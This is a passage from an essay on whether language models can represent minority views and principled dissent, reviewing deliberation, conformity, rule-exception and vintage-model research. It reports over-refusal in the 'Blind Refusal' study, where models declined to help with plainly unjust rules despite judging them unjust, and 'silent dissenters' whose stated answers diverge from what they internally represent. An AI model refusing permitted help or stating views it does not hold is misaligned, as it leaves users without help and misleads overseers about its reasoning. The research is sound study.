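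But neither method identifies the people who hold the less common position. If 60% of participants opposed tariffs and 40% supported them, neither row of the table would show whether the summaries treated the 40% worse. Some people who felt outnumbered held ordinary opinions, such as the participant who was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data. The algorithm picked out people with unusual reasons, such as one who supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%.

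The scoring is another source of doubt, because the trained judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48, though this was much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model). The judge might give hesitant or vague opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, and the researchers note that people who felt outnumbered often wrote that way. The random check cannot rule this out. The evidence that summaries neglect unusual opinions is consistent, but the gap is mostly small and its cause is unclear. The scores measure whether a summary captures an opinion's meaning, which is more than mentioning the opinion but less than stating it. To find out whether a summary states an opinion, researchers would have to ask the person who wrote the opinion.

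### Letting the minority object

The Habermas Machine gives people that chance. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind to write statements that a divided group could endorse. Participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The procedure for each question was as follows:

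1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions in a simulated election.
4. The group ranks the leading drafts, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the group ranks those.

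The simulated election does not by itself protect a minority. Suppose four members of a group would rate draft X 7 out of 7 and draft Y 6, while the fifth would rate X 1 and Y 6. Draft Y has the higher total, 30 to 29, and nobody dislikes it, but X wins the election because four of the five people rank it first. Y would win under a rule that considered only the least satisfied person. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, notes that an earlier version could use such a rule.

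The essay reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority's critiques more than proportional weight. In a group split four to one, proportional weight would be about a fifth for the lone dissenter. Participants preferred the revised statements in 64% to 68% of choices across three sets of groups. In a further experiment by Tessler and colleagues with 245 people, groups ranked revisions higher when the system had been given the critiques than when it had not, so the critiques themselves had helped.

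Tessler and colleagues also compared the system with human mediators, and participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the system's statements better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in whether they included the minority's. This comparison left out the round of critiques, the step that seems to have helped minorities most.

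These results are compatible with the study of summaries. One person in five is a much larger minority than one in a thousand, and Tessler and colleagues had trained their system to win each member's approval. In the study of summaries, people couldn't ask for a correction if a summary left out their opinion. The comparison suggests that a second round for corrections might help, though neither study tried one with a thousand people.

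A statement of common ground also serves a different purpose from a statement of dissent. Tessler and colleagues measured each side's weight by comparing the meaning of texts, and a statement can become closer in meaning to a critique just by acknowledging it. A sentence like "we should take concerns about younger voters' maturity seriously" mentions an objection without showing that the dissenter thinks it decisive. Support for the majority's position rose after the discussions, so the system could give a dissenter extra weight in the text while the group moved away from her view.

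### Simulated groups agree too often

In a simulated discussion, a model plays each participant in turn, and a minority view survives only if the model playing its holder keeps defending it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared such discussions with those of real groups working on the Wason card task, a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right answer is to turn over the vowel and the odd number, but most people get it wrong.

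Shao took 100 groups from a public collection of these discussions and created an *agent*, a copy of a language model with its own instructions, for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its human counterpart gave before the discussion. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before replying.

How often the human groups reached full agreement depends on how we count the people who never spoke, about a fifth of participants. If we assume they kept their last recorded answer, 24% of groups agreed. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, 51.1% did. Simulations of those 45 groups agreed 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, which is 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points higher than in the human groups. A separate comparison of 98 groups, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost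 the same gaps. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the data, but the gaps were larger in the originally planned comparison of all 100 groups.

The agents could agree on a wrong answer. In one version, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not rely on remembering the famous solution. In another, the agents could not see one another's messages. The table covers all 100 groups.

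| | Chat: all agree | Of all groups, agree on a wrong answer | Reasoning: all agree | Of all groups, agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cards | 86.0% | 32.0% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Words on the cards | 80.0% | 43.3% | 98.7% | 74.0% |
| Original cards, messages hidden | 31.0% | 4.7% | 91.0% | 0% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement came from the discussion. When the agents worked alone, full agreement fell by almost two-thirds, and agreement on a wrong answer nearly disappeared. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly agreed before the discussion began. They were copies of one model and tended to solve the puzzle in the same way once they set aside their starting answers. A minority view in such a group could therefore disappear without any pressure from the other agents.

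Only 34.6% of the agents defended their starting answers to the end in chat mode, and 17.1% in reasoning mode. However, 85.6% of the changes in reasoning mode were towards the right answer on the original cards, and correcting a wrong answer to a logic puzzle is not a failure to represent dissent. The groups were still inaccurate as simulations of particular people, because half of the human groups had continued to disagree.

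Telling the agents to stay in role reduced full agreement in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their starting answers at every turn brought no further improvement.

It is unclear whether the result extends to moral questions. Shao also replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI to hire people, and the agents held on to their opinions more firmly than the students had. This is at most a hint of the opposite result, because the discussion involved only 20 students in five groups. A moral question has no solution for copies of a model to arrive at independently, so one source of agreement may be missing.

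### Giving way to a majority

Shao's groups could contain several minorities or none. Researchers need to put a single agent against a united group to test whether it yields to a majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) did this with factual questions and four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that agents often yield to unanimous peers, and the researchers wanted to know whether yielding changes an agent's belief or only its stated answer.

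To find out, the researchers looked for a premise that the agent never states. For example, if a question asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to represent "France" to reach "Paris". If its peers all say "Rome" and it goes along with them, but its internal activity still represents "France", it has kept the original premise while stating the majority's answer. The researchers call such an agent a *silent dissenter*, and report that agents which yielded still represented their original premise. They caution that a represented premise is not a belief. Even so, the finding means that a transcript can overstate how much the agents in a group agree.

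*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studied groups in which the silent dissenters are the majority. In each group, the prompts gave 80% of the agents a private objection to a policy and the belief that others supported it. GPT-4o-mini agents conformed 55–65% of the time, whether the group had 10 members or 40. But their prompts also gave them the goal of "fitting in", so much of this conformity may be obedience to the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can play someone who agrees in public but has private doubts. It gives little evidence about what an agent would do if instructed to persuade the others.

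Whether an agent does harm by giving way to the majority depends on who is right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates cases in which an agent abandons its answer for a better majority answer from cases in which it adopts a worse one. In groups of language models, a single switch to a worse answer could cancel the benefit of working together. The researchers also found that a simple model of majority pressure fit these groups better than human groups.

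People conform too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants who heard everyone else misjudge the length of a line gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) found that a minority can also influence a majority, though the effect was small and depended on the minority being consistent. They put two actors in groups with four real participants and showed them blue slides. When the actors called every slide green, the participants said "green" about 8% of the time. When the actors did so for only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was about 1%. Charlan Nemeth (1986) argued that dissent is useful even if it persuades no one, because a persistent minority leads others to consider more possibilities, even when it is wrong.

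If the same holds for simulated groups, when an agent drops its view early, the group loses both a dissenting vote and objections that might have made the other agents think again. The discussion may then be a poor guide to what a real group would have considered. In Shao's replays, most agents did not persist long enough to have the influence that Moscovici and colleagues observed. However, the actors in the 1969 experiment followed a script, and a developer can similarly instruct an agent never to change its mind. Such an agent would be consistent, but it would ignore good arguments as readily as bad ones.

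None of these experiments gives a lone agent a moral view, with reasons, and records how it responds to objections over several turns. A suitable test would first vary only the number of opponents, then only their arguments. A conforming agent would abandon its view as the number of opponents rose, while an agent defending the view for its reasons would keep it when nine opponents repeated one bad argument, but might concede to a single opponent with a good one.

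## Can pattern completion produce principled dissent?

Most of the evidence so far concerns views that a prompt states or that people have already written down. Principled dissent can require more, because the dissenter may have to reach a conclusion that nobody around her accepts. A simple argument suggests that a language model cannot do this:

1. A language model produces what is likely in its context.
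2. What is likely reflects what most people do.
3. Principled dissent departs from what most people do.
4. A language model therefore cannot produce principled dissent, except by chance.

Premise 1 describes how language models work, and it remains true after preference training because that training only changes which outputs are likely. Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of dissent. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premise 2.

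### Is the likely answer the majority's answer?

Academic writing about language models often makes versions of premise 2. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that predicting the next word favours common continuations and smooths over outliers. The 90/10 calculation counts against this, since the best predictor still gives the minority continuation a 10% probability. Preference training and greedy decoding can remove that minority share, however.

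In the legal essay *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) defend a stronger version. In their account, developers train models on internet text, in which the majority's languages and assumptions dominate. Training compresses this text into billions of numbers, so nobody can trace an output to its source or remove a single influence. Techniques such as RLHF then adjust the output but leave the underlying knowledge unchanged. Minority ways of thinking are therefore "not censored but absorbed". A religious school that plans its lessons with AI would import a secular Western outlook.

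This may describe defaults fairly, but premise 2 has to hold in every context. The school's teachers can ask for lessons that start from their own faith, and steering experiments show that current models' answers change a lot when a prompt describes someone's beliefs. The word "majority" is also doubtful, because a default reflects whoever wrote the most text, and those writers may be a minority of the world's people. Abiri and Towfigh describe the training text as overwhelmingly English-language and Western, yet most people do not speak English.

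Premise 2 also leaves out *higher-order patterns*, which are general principles or ways of reasoning that appear across many cases and can conflict with common practice in one of them. Suppose that 10% of newspaper columnists apply the principle that it is wrong to hurt animals for entertainment, while the other 90% follow custom. The principled columnists condemn each of bullfighting, fox hunting and circus tiger acts 90% of the time, and the others condemn each 30% of the time. For horse racing, the figures are 90% and 5%. A model has to continue a column on horse racing, and its context includes some of the same writer's earlier columns.

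| Earlier columns condemning a practice | Probability that the writer is principled | Probability that the column condemns horse racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 75% | 69% |

Each earlier column triples the odds that the writer is principled, because 90% is three times 30%. After three columns, condemning horse racing is the likely continuation, even though few columnists condemn it. The model can predict this even if nobody in the training text condemned horse racing, provided it can estimate the 90% from how principled writers treat other animals. A real model might not have learned the principle that well. It might have learned only which opinions usually go together, as the results on personas with unusual combinations of views suggest.

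The same example casts doubt on the words "except by chance". Without earlier columns, a model would still condemn horse racing about one time in seven. Given four such sports to judge, it would condemn all of them in about one text in 15, because the first condemnation becomes part of the context and makes the next more likely. If the four judgments were independent, each at the original rate, the figure would be about one text in 3,000. Chance can therefore decide whether a text starts to dissent, while the rest follows from the principle. In a new conversation, however, the model would start again at one in seven, unlike an official who refuses a bribe today and will refuse another tomorrow.

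### Identity as a source of reform

Leibo and colleagues, who model human conduct as pattern completion, anticipate the worry that a theory of appropriate behaviour favours the status quo. Following March and Olsen, they reply that people demand reform because of who they think they are at least as often as because they have calculated costs and benefits. A trade unionist who considers what a person like her does about a pay cut will probably decide to organise against it. A Quaker asked about slavery in 1850 would probably have condemned it.

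This defeats premise 2 wherever an identity already includes the dissent. Benjamin Lay's case is harder, because the typical Philadelphia Quaker of the 1730s tolerated slavery. To make his protest likely, we would have to describe him more narrowly, as a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados and took the ban on violence literally. But we know which details to include only because we know what he did. The explanation is weak unless we can also use it to predict which other Quakers would protest.

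Leibo and colleagues' account of how norms change mostly helps explain how dissent spreads, not why the first person dissented. In their account, people learn what to disapprove of from what others disapprove of, and younger generations replace older ones. People who privately dislike a norm abandon it when they see that doing so has become less risky. They also cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group.

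### Ingrained norms and stated principles

Other parts of the theory make a lone dissenter even harder to explain. Leibo and colleagues distinguish *explicit norms*, such as speed limits, which people can put into standard words, from *implicit norms*, such as how close to stand to a friend, which people can recognise but not state precisely. Explicit norms guide behaviour from within the context, like an instruction in a prompt, while implicit norms are part of the prediction network itself, like a habit in a language model's weights.

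When an implicit norm conflicts with an explicit one in private, Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow the implicit norm. They draw on research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about harmless but shocking acts, such as eating one's pet dog after it has died or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People often condemned these acts even when they could not find a reason that fitted the facts. Leibo and colleagues think these people also accepted the explicit norm that acts are permissible if they are neither harmful nor unfair, but that this norm was too weak to change their verdict. In public, the threat of punishment matters more, and people tend to follow whichever norm protects them from disapproval.

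Lay should have given in on both counts. The custom he opposed was ingrained, and the Quakers could and did punish him for opposing it. His principle, that people should treat others as they wish to be treated, is what Leibo and colleagues call a proverb. They consider proverbs poor guides to conduct because a rule short enough to remember leaves out the detail that hard cases need.

The theory therefore implies, correctly, that people like Lay are rare, and it allows for exceptions. Leibo and colleagues say that an explicit norm can become implicit with enough repetition. Lay applied his principles to what he ate and wore, so by 1738 they may have been as ingrained in him as slaveholding was in his neighbours. But this explanation conflicts with the simplifying assumption that people who share a culture have nearly the same prediction network. If practice had changed Lay's network, the average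 Quaker's network could not be used in its place.

Leibo and colleagues also hold that a reason justifies an act to a group only if it meets the group's own standards of reasoning. By this test, Lay's argument did not justify his protest to the Quakers who disowned him, although their successors accepted much the same argument a generation later. This is a plausible account of persuasion, but principled dissent requires only that dissenters apply their reasons to other cases. Lay did so before his meeting agreed with him, and a language model's output could meet the same standard without anyone's approval.

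Leibo and colleagues expect people in private to favour ingrained norms over stated ones. The steering results are mixed on whether language models do the same. Unlike people in that account, models usually followed a description of someone's beliefs over their own defaults, but the descriptions worked less well for unusual combinations of views.

### Choosing the principle that condemns

Even if a model reliably applies whatever principle it is given, most practices fall under several. Quakers in the 1730s believed in treating others as they wished to be treated and in avoiding violence, both of which condemned slavery. They also believed in respecting property and in keeping the peace among themselves, which slaveholders could use in their defence. The probability that a model condemns a practice is the sum, over all the principles it might apply, of

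P(principle | practice) × P(condemn | principle, practice).

The first factor is how likely the model is to apply a given principle, which it learns from people who mostly accept the practice. The second is how well it applies that principle. Suppose 95% of the texts about slaveholding treat it as a matter of property and 5% as a matter of treating others as oneself. Writers condemn it 2% of the time in the first group and 90% of the time in the second. A model that has learned these figures perfectly will condemn slaveholding 6.4% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064. If prompted to apply the second principle, it will condemn slaveholding 90% of the time.

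The *selection problem* is that whoever names the relevant principle in the prompt has already done much of the dissenter's reasoning. A user who asks whether slaveholding is consistent with treating others as oneself must already suspect that it isn't. A developer could instead train a model to look for conflicts between practices and principles, or the model could list every principle that might apply before it reaches a verdict. The list would include the neglected principle, but also the principles used to defend the practice, so the model would still have to decide between them.

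One way to judge an excuse is to apply it to a case in which the reader would reject it. The Germantown petitioners did this in their 1688 protest against slavery, when they reminded readers how much people at sea feared being captured and sold as slaves in Turkey. No Quaker would have thought that a buyer's property rights justified keeping those captives. A model can make the same check by swapping the people in a case and comparing its verdicts. But the check gives false alarms. For example, a judge would not want to go to prison, yet that does not show that prisons are wrong. To recognize the false alarm, the model has to know which differences between people matter, and it learns that from the same training text.

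Human dissenters face the selection problem too. Thousands of people knew the same principle as Lay and still bought slaves. Leibo and colleagues describe one way people avoid applying a principle: someone who feels obliged to give money to the distant poor might note that richer people don't give and decide that the obligation is not hers. But people and models get their context from different sources. Enslaved people needed nobody to tell them which principle applied, and Lay had seen in Barbados what slavery involved. A model starts most conversations with only its weights and the prompt. This difference is a better reason for scepticism than premise 2, but it concerns the context a model receives, not what pattern completion can do with it.

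### Tests of when a rule should give way

Part of principled dissent is recognising when a rule does not deserve obedience. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests this separately, using 148 short cases about three rules. Two are familiar rules against jumping a queue and interfering with other people's property. The researchers invented the third, a ban on "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp, so models were unlikely to have read about its exceptions. They varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit and who would suffer.

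| Case | People who said it was OK |
|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar orders without queuing | 88% |
| A passenger whose flight leaves in three hours skips the queue | 5% |
| The camp bans cannonballs because of the noise, but a bee is attacking a child | 70% |
| The camp bans cannonballs to keep artwork dry, and a child jumps quietly but makes a big splash | 32% |

They then prompted InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to reason through several steps before answering. This beat the best existing model by 6.2% on F1, which penalises both missed and false exceptions. This suggests that reasoning about a rule's purpose helped, at least in models that are now obsolete. But the correct answer in each case was the one most people gave. A model that gave the same answer as the 32% on the splash would have lost marks however good its reasons, so the test measures how well a model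 predicts the exceptions most people accept.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how current models respond when users ask for help breaking a rule. The researchers used 1,290 invented requests about rules from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers and landlords. Some of the rules were fair. The rest did not deserve obedience, for example because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was absurd or the user had a conscientious objection. The researchers gave the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 also classified all the replies, without being told which model had written each one.

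The models gave usable help breaking 24.6% of the bad rules and 4.2% of the fair ones. Grok 4 helped break 58% of the bad rules, but also 33.5% of the fair ones, so it was mainly more permissive. GPT-5.4 helped break about 10% of the bad rules whether or not it reasoned at length first. In more than half of their refusals, the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience, although GPT-5.4 classified the replies and human reviewers found that it overcounted these cases.

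Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can reason about a rule's legitimacy without acting on the result. A developer might reply that a model cannot check a user's story, or that helping could be dangerous for other reasons. Danger explains only some of the refusals, since the models refused 59.6% of the requests that involved bad rules and needed no dangerous knowledge. The first reply is harder to dismiss, because a false story would look the same as a true one.

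Majority opinion does not explain these refusals either. The researchers kept only cases in which a moderate, impartial observer would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. The models therefore refused to act on a judgment that most people share, probably because developers had trained them not to help people break rules. The study does not show whether a model would reach a judgment that most people reject.

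To find out, researchers could give a model a principle and ask it to judge four equal groups of practices:

| | Principle permits it | Principle condemns it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people accept it | Model should approve | Model should condemn |
| Most people reject it | Model should approve | Model should condemn |

A model that always sided with the majority, or always opposed it, would get half the cases right. Only a model that followed the principle would do well in all four groups. This would test how well a model applies a principle, but it would not address the selection problem, because the prompt supplies the principle.

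### Models that have read only old text

Dissent would be more convincing from a model that had never read any criticism of the practice it objected to, because it could not be repeating that criticism. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made an early attempt to build models of past opinion. They further trained two sizes of Llama 3 separately on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models. They then tested algorithms that receive each century's preferences in turn and try to predict the values of later centuries.

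Algorithms that projected past changes forward did not reliably beat those that only kept up with the present. The best projection algorithm scored higher with RLHF (29.5 to 23.3) but slightly lower with DPO (31.3 to 31.7). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Projecting a trend is also different from reasoning about a principle. A projection made in 1840 might have predicted the end of slavery because opposition was growing, but there was little such growth to project in 1730.

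The models are unsuitable for testing dissent in any case, because Llama 3 was first trained on modern text, and further training on 18th-century books does not remove the information about how the argument over slavery ended. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the models reflected historical values only to a limited extent.

Newer projects avoid the first problem by training models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call these "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie* (2026), and credit the phrase to the researcher Owain Evans. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models by bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

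| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Bits per byte on text before that date | Increase on later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 41% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 40% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1, for comparison | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 42% |

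All the models predict later text less well, as expected if they were not trained on it. But an average over a large body of text would hardly change if the training data included a few modern documents, and a few might be enough to reveal a moral argument. An old book with a modern introduction could reveal one.

None of these models can show whether a machine could have reached Lay's conclusion independently, because they were all trained on some text from after 1865, when the United States abolished slavery. They are better suited to testing norms that changed later. Around 1785, for example, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. He never published it, and it did not appear in full until 1978. A model trained only on text from before 1931 could have learned his general principle from his published work, but not this application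 of it. If the model reached Bentham's conclusion from that principle, its answer would contradict most of its training text, which supported punishment. France had stopped punishing such acts in 1791, and writers such as Edward Carpenter had defended same-sex love before 1931, so researchers would have to remove texts containing these precedents before training.

Hindsight could also enter through later training. According to the Hugging Face model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the developers used material from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides to teach the conversational version of talkie to follow instructions. They then used preference training with a language model as the judge. If that judge had been trained on modern text, it could have rewarded modern moral opinions. The etiquette manuals might instead have made the model more conventional. A test of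 dissent should therefore start from the base model.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of questions, because researchers know which old practices people came to condemn. They would need to ask about practices that people still accept as well. The surviving text is biased too, because later generations were more likely to reprint and digitise the writers they agreed with.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) put moral questions to talkie to study whether people can understand the outlook of another period. People could first question the model freely, and then had to predict whether it would call each of 12 situations good, bad or neither, and why. The researchers compared these predictions with one stored answer per question, favouring the position the model took most often. This method suits that purpose, but a study of dissent would also need the less common answers, and would have to check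 whether the reasons in them held in other cases.

A series of models with different cutoff dates would be more informative than a single model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several such series. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT has one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could prompt every version with the same principle and practice, and find the earliest one whose output condemns the practice. If that version's training text contained no criticism of the practice, repetition could not explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because these models are small by current standards and may reason badly.

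### When models write the training text

Future models will learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, which could make minority patterns rarer. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that this threatens communities that already have little text online. They are concerned about *model collapse*, in which models trained on other models' output lose quality and variety, starting with the rarest material. They cite an estimate that AI had generated about 30% of the internet's content by 2025.

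How much of its share of the training text a minority view loses depends on whether people keep writing. Suppose a view makes up 10% of human text, and appears a tenth as often in each model's output as in that model's training text. The table shows the view's share of the training text if models write all of each new corpus, and if they write 30% of it.

| Corpus | Models write everything | Models write 30% |
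|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 1% | 7.3% |
| Third | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| Fourth | 0.01% | 7.2% |

In the last column, the human writers restore the view each time, and its share settles at 7.2%. Very rare views can also disappear by chance. If a view appears in one document in a million, and a perfectly accurate model writes a new corpus of a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain the view. Only new human writing could then bring it back.

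Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most dramatic results come from unrealistic experiments in which each generation's output replaces the real data, and that the outcome in practice may be better. They also cite work suggesting that even 1% of synthetic text can reduce the benefit of adding more data. However, that work measures general performance, not what happens to any particular view.

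The constant human share in the table may also be too optimistic, since people could begin to write like the models they use. Sourati and colleagues cite research that found declining variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. But people can disagree completely in the same style, so this is only indirect evidence that minority views are disappearing. Pattison and colleagues describe another way these views could disappear. People once shared advice about unjust rules on public forums, where others could find it later. If they ask chatbots instead, and the chatbots refuse to answer, less of that advice will reach future training text.

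These losses would probably harm recorded traditions more than general principles. A small sect's pamphlets may exist in only a few places, while the idea of treating others as oneself appears in a great many texts. A future model might therefore lose what a particular group of dissenters wrote but retain the principle they argued from.

### Verdicts on the three kinds of dissent

The sceptical argument fails for dissent that repeats a recorded tradition. When the context describes a Quaker abolitionist in 1850, condemning slavery is the likely continuation, and the same holds for the views of other traditions that left plenty of text. Models are less reliable on small or poorly recorded traditions, because they may invent details or replace unusual opinions with more familiar ones.

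A language model could in theory turn a shared principle against a shared practice, because a principle that appears across many cases can make an unpopular verdict likely in a new one. Current models can probably do this in many cases when someone names the principle and the practice, although existing tests do not measure it directly. There is no good evidence yet that they can find such a conflict without a hint. Bentham's unpublished essay offers one way to test for this ability, and success there would be much stronger evidence than a correct answer about slavery from a model trained on Douglass's writing.

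The case that pattern completion can produce principled dissent is weakest for wrongs that have no name. Pattern completion does not prevent a model from grouping stories like Carmita Wood's under a new term, since a model can combine familiar words in new ways. But it could propose many other groupings just as fluently, and most would be useless. People who had lived through such events would have to decide which term fitted their experience and start using it, as the women who met to discuss Wood's case did.
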